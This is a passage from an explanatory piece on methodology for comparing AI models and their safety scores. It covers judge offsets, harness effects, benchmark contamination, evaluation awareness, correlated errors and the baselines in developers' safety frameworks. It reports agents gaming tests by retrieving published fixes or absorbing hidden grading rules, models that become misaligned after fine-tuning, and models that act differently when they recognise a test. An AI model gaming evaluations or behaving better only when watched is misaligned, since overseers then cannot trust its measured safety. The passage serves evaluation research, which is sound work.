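The change should also be large enough to move both scores, because a change that affects neither model tests very little. Suppose a reworded prompt lowers A's score by 8.2 points and B's by 8.0. The average loss is 8.1 points and the gap changes by 0.2, so the rejection ratio is about 40. But if the standard error of the change in the gap is 1 point, the true change could be as large as 1.8 points, and the ratio could be as low as about 4.5. At that ratio, an everyday disturbance of 3 points would leave an error of at most 0.7 points in the gap, if the models respond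 to it in a similar way.

Domingues and colleagues made a check of this kind by having two judges, a Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini, score all the answers from the original and fine-tuned models. These are the average shifts that the two judges gave for the four models with the largest:

| Model | Llama judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.551 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.299 | 0.313 |
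| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.237 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.208 | 0.232 |

The largest relative change is about 11 per cent, for Gemma, which is well below a quarter. Domingues and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of the cut-offs that decide which answers count as coherent and which as misaligned. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of the shift's size was at most 12 per cent of its average for every model with a noticeable shift.

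The gap between two versions can be this stable even when their individual scores are not. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A researcher who took each version's score from a different paper could therefore find a threefold difference between identical models if the papers scored answers differently.

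Swapping judges can't reveal a mistake that both make. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two judges used by Domingues and colleagues had an agreement of 0.80 with each other but only about 0.60 with a human reader. The human sample deliberately included many difficult cases, which lowers the second figure, but the judges may still share some mistakes. Human labels for each arm, as described in the previous section, would test this better than a third AI judge.

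Kaplan's September study shows why offsets between judges need to be checked for each version, not just overall. Claude Opus 5 rated answers 0.36 points lower than the main judge did, but that offset cancels if it is the same for every version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no overall offset, but its offsets for individual versions ran to about 0.2 points either way, so the gap between two versions could change by as much as 0.4, more than the threshold of 0.3. With fewer than 30 answers per version, much of this variation may be noise, so the check is undecided by the rule above.

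A change in wording can affect the two versions differently, in which case it does not cancel. On ordinary questions, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers after fine-tuning on either the educational or the secure code, so the two versions barely differed. Dubiński and colleagues then added a note to every question saying that it was for a class and had legitimate purposes. The educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while the secure version still gave almost none. The note resembled the requests in the educational training set, and it brought out behaviour that the ordinary questions had not revealed.

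The same thing happened with a GPT-4o model whose training data was 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 22 per cent when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. Experimenters who find an interaction this large should report the gap for each wording separately, because an average would not be accurate for either wording.

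## What two AI systems cannot share

Two models from different companies lack the common vocabulary and training that two fine-tuned versions of one model have, and an experimenter can't add these afterwards. The boundary between each system and the shared path determines whether a difference between the models is a disturbance or part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

### The boundary between system and path

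Someone comparing the weights of two models should treat the harness as part of the shared path. For someone choosing a coding agent, the harness is part of each arm, because it comes with the model. A customer choosing between subscriptions compares whole products, which also include default settings, server speed and price.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models under each of four harnesses. Two of the models scored as follows on 45 software repair tasks, with four attempts at each:

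| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |
| Pi CLI | 35.6% | 52.2% |
| Codex CLI | 36.1% | 30.6% |
| Average | 33.8% | 44.2% |

MiniMax leads by 31 points under OpenCode and trails by almost 6 under Codex CLI. With so few tasks the 6 points could be luck, but a swing of 36 points hardly could. Which model is better therefore depends on the comparison:

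| What the experimenter compares | What to hold equal | Result on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tasks, machines, effort and a set of harnesses | MiniMax ahead by 10 points on average |
| Models with their harnesses | Tasks, machines and effort | MiniMax ahead by 27 points, each with its best harness |
| Products | Tasks and what the customer pays | Depends on the prices |

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how much this choice affects a ranking. They analysed 29,923 agent runs on nine tests, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models alone, tested on $n$ tasks under $k$ harnesses, it is

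$$\text{reliability}=\frac{M}{M+\dfrac{T}{n}+\dfrac{H}{k}+\dfrac{E}{nk}}.$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models, $T$ is the variance from tasks that suit some models better than others, $H$ is the variance from harnesses that suit some models better than others, and $E$ is leftover noise. A harness that helps every model equally does not appear in the formula because its effect cancels. The interaction $H$ does not cancel, and adding tasks does not reduce it.

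Rankings of complete systems had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The lowest was for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, where even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. From 0.153, the formula implies that doubling the number of harnesses would raise reliability to about 0.27, and that reaching 0.75 would take about 17 times as many. These estimates are rough because each test used only two or three harnesses.

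### Test questions in the training data

If 30 per cent of the questions were in one model's training data, and the model would otherwise have missed half of those, its score could rise by 15 points with no gain in ability. The other model's score would not change, so the difference between the two scores would change by the full 15 points.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures this disturbance with a known amount of contamination. One copy of a small Qwen model was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of the questions from six mathematics and science tests. The first copy averaged 42.5 per cent on those tests and the second 53.3 per cent. The second copy's advantage was 18 points on AIME 2025 and zero on AMC 2023, so the same contamination can affect two tests very differently.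 A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2 per cent, so a high score alone is not evidence of contamination.

Companies seldom publish their training data, but a model's output can reveal what was in it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a check on four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems with their reference solutions, in one case including a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

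The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 tests:

| Model | Ordinary score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, and on HumanEval it lowers ERNIE's score from 100 per cent to 4 per cent. But it is too harsh to estimate ability, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

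The two columns are more useful as limits on each model's score without leaks. If the check found every leak, ERNIE's score lies between 68.55 and 85.17, and DeepSeek's between 76.48 and 77.95. ERNIE could then be from 9.4 points behind DeepSeek to 8.7 points ahead, so these results don't show which model is better. The check counted only complete, word-for-word copies, so it probably missed some leaks, and the true range is wider.

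Agents can also pick up the hidden rules that a test uses for grading. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this match could be a coincidence. But when Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 63 tasks, its output contained apparent hidden rules in nine of them, while output from its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in only one. Even successive versions of one company's model may therefore have been exposed to different material.

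An agent can also find the answer during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63 per cent of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real bugs. An experimenter can prevent this in both arms by hiding the project's later history and restricting internet access, but has no comparable remedy for what a model learned in training.

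Fresh questions, written after both models finished training, are the best substitute, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. According to VentureBeat, leading models' scores fell within a 30-point range on SWE-Bench Pro but spread across a 70-point range on DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 per cent on the first and zero on the second. Contamination of the older test might explain part of that drop, but harder tasks would also push a weaker model's score towards zero.

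Changing familiar tasks slightly keeps the difficulty closer to the original. A test called MaxxBench does this to 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase file names. When the researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both sets, the scores were:

| | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
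| Gap | 8.0 points | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |

Both models' scores fell a lot, but most of the drop was common to the two and cancelled out in the gap between them. The gap changed by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks and only two attempts at each modified one.

### Wording and format

A prompt is shared by two models only in that both receive the same characters. Their vocabularies differ, so each model splits those characters into a different sequence of tokens. Each has also been trained on its own company's preferred formats for instructions, examples and tool calls. The same prompt can therefore suit one model better than the other.

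Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the general effect of a prompt, which cancels in a comparison, from its interaction with the model. If the interaction has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each model, and the experimenter averages over $V$ prompts, wording contributes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{V}}$$

to the standard error of the gap. The number of questions does not appear in this term. As a test grows, the usual margin of error shrinks towards zero while the error from wording stays the same size.

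The choice of judge has the same effect. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. With 2,000 comparisons, a 95 per cent interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small.

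Wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in the safety data, while the choice of judge accounted for 44 per cent. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, average scores under four wordings ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many replies before the models gave an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would raise wording's share of the variance from 2.7 per cent to 70 per cent. Messing also cites an earlier finding that formatting alone changed one model's accuracy by 76 points. An experimenter should therefore first check that the scoring software can read both models' answers. If it can, rewording a well-formed multiple-choice question may matter little.

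Small tests can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku on 15 customer-service tasks. Sonnet led by one task with the ordinary set-up and by three when the prompt included worked examples. But repeating Sonnet's run with nothing changed raised its score by two tasks, from 0.733 to 0.867. This null test shows that chance alone could have widened the gap from one task to three.

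Instead of giving both models the same prompt, an experimenter can give each the prompt that suits it best, after an equal search. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this while measuring how well models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put the same five to every model. Li and colleagues used this procedure:

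1. Write 20 questions, such as whether a conversation seems to serve a real need.
2. Put them to each model on a fifth of the records.
3. Try every combination of up to five questions, 21,699 in all, and keep the one that works best for that model.
4. Measure the model with its own combination.

The results are AUROC scores, where AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. The final scores of the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so an error that large could change their order considerably. For GPT-5.4, the fixed questions worked about as well as its own selection.

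Every model had the same 20 candidate questions and the same search. But the comparison would still be unfair if the 20 happened to include more good questions for one company's models.

### Harness and effort

A harness supplies more than wording. An experimenter can run both models in a common harness or run each in the harness its maker built.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) argues for a common harness, with no code written for any particular model. Commercial harnesses change with each release, so nobody can reproduce an old score, and part of any lead may be due to better engineering of the harness. To check for bias, the researchers counted how often the common harness rejected a model's tool calls as badly formed. It rejected 3.3 per cent overall, and three models from other companies had fewer rejections than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tool format therefore probably didn't favour Claude, but a harness's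 memory or stopping rules can also favour a model.

One argument against a common harness is that it can understate how well a model performs in practice. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Zhang and colleagues found much bigger effects on some tests. On LOCA-Bench, which requires long-range planning, MiniMax scored 87 per cent with Codex CLI and between 13 and 24 per cent with the other three harnesses. On ClawMark, a test of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 with OpenCode and about 12 with either Codex CLI or Pi CLI, while MiniMax scored at least 54 with all four.

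All of Kimi's runs with Codex CLI ended normally, so counting crashes would not have revealed its problem. In 40 per cent of its runs with Pi CLI, Kimi planned an action in its reasoning but failed to issue it. Those runs scored barely lower than the rest, so this failure does not explain the low average.

Other studies found less cause for concern. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance, though the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) suggests two reasons why rankings mostly stay the same when the harness changes. A harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and harnesses built around a single model may be a minority.

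Those reasons apply best to models that are far apart. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six harnesses, and estimated that the interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. By the formula above, a gap measured under one harness would typically be wrong by about 5 points, and averaging over six would reduce that to 2. The published margins of error separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but margins that also accounted for harnesses and the choice of tasks separated none. The swings that Zhang and colleagues saw are far larger than 3.5 points, so an allowance estimated from one test and set of harnesses may be much too small for another.

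Whichever harness the experimenter chooses, the two models also need equal effort, which can mean at least three things.

| Held equal | The question it answers | What it fails to hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Which model makes better use of a fixed amount of output? | Text per token, price per token |
| Time | Which one gets more done by a deadline? | Server speed and load |
| Money | Which is the better buy? | Profit margins and discounts |

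Comparing two systems at equal cost rather than with equal numbers of attempts can reverse the result. On the 45 repair tasks, GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI succeeded in 65.6 per cent of its attempts and MiniMax with OpenCode in 62.8 per cent. In four attempts, MiniMax solved 82.2 per cent of the tasks at least once. If four MiniMax attempts cost as much as one by GPT-5.5, and the user could reliably recognise a working repair, MiniMax would lead by about 17 points at equal cost. With four attempts each, GPT-5.5 would be ahead again, at 86.7 per cent.

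METR (2026) faced the problem when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, regardless of harness, but worried that the commercial harnesses might need more. To check, it plotted each agent's score at every smaller budget, counting unfinished runs as failures. A sudden rise just before the limit would suggest that the agent was rushing to submit its work.

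Curves like these can show whether one system leads at every budget or only at some, but not how an agent would have behaved if it had known from the start that its budget was smaller. A cap may also affect results less than its size suggests. When a small Qwen model worked on the repair tasks with Pi CLI, 5 per cent of its runs used about 83 per cent of the tokens, and almost all of the tokens went to failed attempts. Stopping those runs early would have saved many tokens and lost few successes.

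### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters most in safety tests, where a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Let $r$ be the share of test runs that a model recognises, and $e$ the average amount by which recognition changes its score. The measured gap then contains an error of

$$r_A e_A - r_B e_B.$$

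If model A recognises 60 per cent of the runs and model B recognises 20 per cent, and recognising a run raises either model's safety score on that run by 10 points, the comparison overstates A's safety relative to B's by 4 points. If recognition doesn't affect the scores, it causes no error, however often the models recognise runs.

The AUROC figures from Li and colleagues show that models differ in how well they recognise tests. But those figures come from asking models directly whether a record is a test, and a model might not consider the question unprompted. Asking may also make every record seem more like a test. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the records, so an equal shift across all of them would not affect it, but Li and colleagues warn that an uneven one would.

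Counting how often models mention a test gives a very different result. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, put the same 1,000 prompts from an honesty test to six open models, three times each. At least a hint of awareness appeared in 0.17 per cent of one model's answers and 6.1 per cent of another's. Internal activations distinguished tests from real use in all six models, but on individual prompts that signal had almost no relation to what the model wrote. Discarding the answers that mention a test would therefore still leave some that the model internally represented as tests.

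The evidence about $e$ is more divided. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got better safety scores. Bharadwaj summarises one of these studies, in which the research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention tests more often. The link between mentioning tests and refusing could also arise if the most obviously harmful requests are the easiest to recognise as tests and the ones models refuse most. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* avoids that problem by changing the models' internal activations directly. Making a model more or less test-aware changed its safety behaviour, and the effect differed between models, which produces an error when they are compared.

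*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, first unchanged and then in four other framings. Of the 140 changes in compliance, 21 were statistically significant, and the largest was a fall of 44 points. A null test with identical harmless prompts produced changes of at most 0.8 points, so software faults can't explain the results.

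The averages suggest something weaker than good behaviour for the examiner's benefit:

| Framing of the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18.0% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |

Telling models that the situation was real made them comply less often, and the drop was slightly larger than when a grader was mentioned. If models behaved well mainly because they were being tested, they should have complied more often when told the situation was real. Perhaps either statement makes a request sound more serious. In a separate experiment, a DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5 per cent of the time when a request was framed as real and 10.7 per cent when framed as hypothetical, but it complied about 11 per cent of the time in both cases. The rest of its answers were mostly ambiguous.

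Telling most open models about a test has a small effect or none that these experiments could detect, but for a few the effect is large enough to reverse a safety ranking. Announcing a test is also a crude substitute for a model working out on its own that it is being tested. An average over many models is a poor guide to the two being compared, so the experimenter has to measure the effect on both.

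More realistic tests help with part of the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from the test environment, such as an unconvincing set of files, from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better files can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable. Some risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to an AI model, so a model given such work can reasonably suspect a test.

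We can still estimate limits for the error that the two systems do not share. Suppose A leads B by 12 points on a safety test, and adding test-like cues raises A's score by at most 5 points and B's by at most 3. Even if one model recognised every run as a test and the other recognised none, A's true lead would be between 7 and 15 points. If the cues could move A's score by 44 points, the measured lead would be weak evidence that A is safer.

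### Choosing between the substitutes

Averaging over many conditions and tuning the conditions for each system can rank two systems differently. On LOCA-Bench, DeepSeek averaged 32.8 per cent over the four harnesses and Kimi 31.1. With each model in its best harness, Kimi led by 54.0 to 50.7. Both differences are small for a test with 75 tasks, but the two methods could still disagree on a larger test. The average applies to a user who picks one of the four harnesses at random, and the best score to a user who has tried them all.

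Averaging over several prompts widens the reported error bar but reduces the real error. Suppose the choice of questions gives the gap between the models' scores a standard error of 2 points, and each prompt shifts the gap at random by about 5. An experimenter who uses one prompt reports a standard error of 2 points, but the true figure is about 5.4. With ten prompts, the reported and true figures are both about 2.5. This works only if the prompts don't systematically favour one model. Ten prompts in the style of A's maker would favour A as much as one would.

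Tuning can remove that bias if the search finds a good prompt for both models. Anthropic warns that differences in failure rates in its own safety audits may partly reflect how well the set-up fitted each model. Tuning also adds a bias if the experimenter chooses the prompt and reports the score using the same questions, because the best of several noisy results is partly lucky. With 27 tries, the luckiest result is on average about two standard deviations too high. Messing simulated 27 tries because Meta had privately tested that many variants of a Llama model on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch. In the simulation, which used a single AI judge and prompt, publishing only the best of 27 equal variants gained 56 rating points, enough to make an evenly matched model look like a 58 per cent favourite. If both companies made 27 tries, much of the luck would cancel. Using separate questions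 for tuning and scoring, as Li and colleagues did when checking their method, removes it even if the numbers of tries differ.

Now suppose that A's true lead is 4 points, that leaked questions add 5, and that the chosen prompt happens to add another 3.

| Substitute | Expected lead | Effect on bias and error bar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Both biases remain, and the error bar ignores them |
| Averaging over neutral prompts | 9 | Turns the wording bias into random error and widens the reported error bar |
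| Tuning each model's prompt on separate questions | 9 | Removes the wording bias if both searches succeed |
| Fresh questions | 7 | Removes the bias from leaks, but a smaller set widens the error bar |
| Fresh questions with averaging or tuning | 4 | Deals with both |
| Limits of 0 to 6 for leaks and 5 either way for wording | 12, true lead between 1 and 17 | Removes no bias and only widens the range |

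Limits look like the weakest choice here, but the other substitutes may not affect evaluation awareness. A new question can look as much like a test as an old one, and a prompt tuned for the highest safety score may make the test easiest to recognise.

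## What a shared path hides

Even a shared path that works perfectly removes everything that affects both arms equally, including things the experimenter may want to measure. If Fizeau had filled both tubes with alcohol instead of water, the fringes would not have moved until the liquid began to flow. He could not use his instrument to measure the refractive index of still water, so he needed a value from elsewhere to predict the shift.

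An instrument with separate beams can measure a refractive index. Suppose one beam passes through a tube of air as long as one of Fizeau's, the other passes through a vacuum, and a pump then empties the tube. About 800 bands go past the eyepiece, and the index of air follows from

$$n-1 = \frac{N\lambda}{L},$$

where $N$ is the number of bands and $L$ the length of the tube. The drawback is that a warm patch in the tube now moves the bands too.

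Like Fizeau's fringes, a gap between two test scores does not reveal how high either score should be.

### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

A test can badly misstate how capable systems are and still rank them well. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. Some tasks had more than one defect. In 16 of the 28, the instructions and the grading disagreed. For example, one task failed any agent that changed even a single byte of a database file, but the instructions did not forbid this. Twelve tasks relied on outside material that had since changed, and eight provided too little time, memory or processing power.

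AI agents first sorted the tasks using the task files, records of earlier runs and public complaints. The published accuracy figures imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired, so human review was essential.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.881 to 0.979. The line that best fits the results is

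$$\text{new score} = 2.1 + 1.04\times\text{old score}.$$

By this formula, agents that scored 50 and 60 per cent on the old version would score about 54 and 64.5 on the new one. Both gain more than 4 points, and the gap between them grows by less than half a point.

The ranking survived because many of the defects caused every agent to fail. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15 per cent to more than 50 per cent, mainly because the repaired grading accepted valid solutions that the old grading had rejected.

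The cancellation was incomplete because 19 of the 28 tasks were hard, and repairing them did little for agents that seldom solve hard tasks. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, partly because some repairs made the grading stricter. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 per cent according to Terminal-Bench.

A high rank correlation is also easier to get when the agents differ widely in ability. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the top 15 entries on the public leaderboard, which are much closer together, and removed suspect tasks instead of repairing them. Several entries moved three or more places, and one rose from seventh to second as its score went from 77.3 to 89.5 per cent. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to large differences in ability, but a poor one to the order of close rivals or the share of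 tasks an agent could do.

### Mistakes that models share

The models can also share faults, and these cancel in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have given 13 and 33 per cent. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, the latter even after controlling for company and other shared characteristics.

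Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because models that have nothing else in common can choose the same tempting option. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models agree on an "error". The figures therefore don't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same data. Still, later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond those leaderboards. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

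In a comparison, two models that both fail on a question tie, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of such double failures as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. If both models fail 20 per cent of the time, they fail together on 4 per cent of questions when their errors are independent, and on 8.8 per cent when the correlation is 0.3.

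Gorbett and colleagues tested how often pairs of models accept the same false claim, using 15 open models from five families and reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced these double failures only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. By another, double failures rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Choosing a second model from another company therefore gives little protection against shared mistakes.

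Here are three made-up pairs of models, each tested on 1,000 harmful requests. A model fails when it helps with the request.

| | Model A fails | Model B fails | Both fail on the same request | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe models | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.4 points |
| Two unsafe models, independent failures | 30% | 30% | 9% | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Two unsafe models, mostly shared failures | 30% | 30% | 27% | 0 | 0.8 points |

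The gap is zero for every pair. The unsafe models in the last row have a smaller standard error than those above them because they differ on fewer requests. A precise zero can therefore mean that two models are dangerous in the same way. As explained earlier, a judge that can't detect some kind of harm would also produce a zero.

### Decisions that need a level

Someone choosing between two models for a job needs to know how their performance differs, but that difference doesn't show whether either model is good enough to use. That decision depends on each model's absolute level of performance. If both give dangerous advice to 30 per cent of patients, the choice between them hardly matters, because neither is safe enough to use in a clinic.

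AI developers face the second kind of decision when a new model might help someone make a weapon or break into critical computer systems. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic contain criteria of both kinds:

| Criterion | Baseline | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
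| OpenAI: help for novices in making known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI: AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI's researchers or pace of progress in 2024 | No |
| Anthropic: help for well-funded teams in making new biological or chemical weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No |
| Anthropic: AI that speeds up AI research | Pace of progress before AI contributed significantly | No |
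| OpenAI: adjusting safeguards after a competitor's release | The competitor's system and safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic: "marginal risk analysis" | Risk from other developers' systems | Yes |

The first four are also comparisons, but their baselines are fixed, so they work as absolute thresholds. A model that crosses one has still crossed it even if a competitor releases something worse the next day.

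Anthropic's criteria come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to place a model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had done so. That decision required stronger safeguards regardless of what other companies' models could do.

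The relative clauses are conditional. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic may argue that its systems add relatively little to the risk others already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when the absolute level of risk is significant, even if its contribution is small.

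### For and against a moving baseline

Under its earlier, stricter policy, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026 because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

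Relative measures also show how much difference a decision makes. If a would-be attacker can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding a second one prevents little harm.

This reasoning is much weaker when the danger comes from the AI system itself. Suppose each developer's system has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster by acting against its makers' wishes. With ten such systems, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 9.6 per cent. Each developer has added to that risk, even though none is worse than its competitors.

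A moving baseline can also hide steady growth in risk. This could happen if developers took turns releasing models and each accepted 10 per cent more risk than the previous release carried.

| Release | Risk (first release = 100) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 10th | 236 | 10% | 136% |
| 20th | 612 | 10% | 512% |

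A reader who looks only at the third column sees the same modest figure each time. OpenAI's conditions would block the simplest version of this race, because they require its safeguards to stay ahead of the competitor's. But the clause doesn't limit the total of several small increases, and stronger safeguards on a more capable model don't guarantee a lower risk. Anthropic's promise to state absolute risk would make the growth visible but might not stop it.

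A fixed baseline, such as the one in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, can reveal gradual change. Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly, and if automation is a plausible cause. A pace that rises by 3 per cent a month doubles in two years, even though each monthly change is small.

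*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and did not think that its newest released model had met the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Even with a fixed baseline, then, evaluators can still disagree about when a model has crossed a threshold.

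The choice of baseline also matters. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it was far faster than it would have been without AI. Progress can be compared with its earlier rate or with what it would have been without AI. Both comparisons measure acceleration, but only the second, which Anthropic rejected, would show how much AI was contributing while other sources of progress slowed.

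### Recovering a level

Michelson and Morley measured the speed of the water with a pressure gauge because their fringes alone could not provide it. An experimenter who knows only the gap between two models also needs a separate measurement. If one model's level is known, the other's is

$$\text{new level} = \text{reference level} + \text{gap}.$$

Suppose an old model fails on an estimated 12 per cent of harmful requests, with a standard error of 3 points, and a comparison puts a new model's failure rate 2 points higher, with a standard error of 1 point on the difference. The estimate for the new model is then 14 per cent, with a standard error of about 3.2 points if the two errors are independent. Measuring the difference perfectly would reduce that only to 3 points, because the uncertainty about the old model's rate would remain.

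An old model can serve as a fixed reference only while its company keeps it available and unchanged. Testers increasingly have to estimate a baseline tied to a past year, such as what a novice would achieve with only the tools of 2021, because fewer people each year can demonstrate it.

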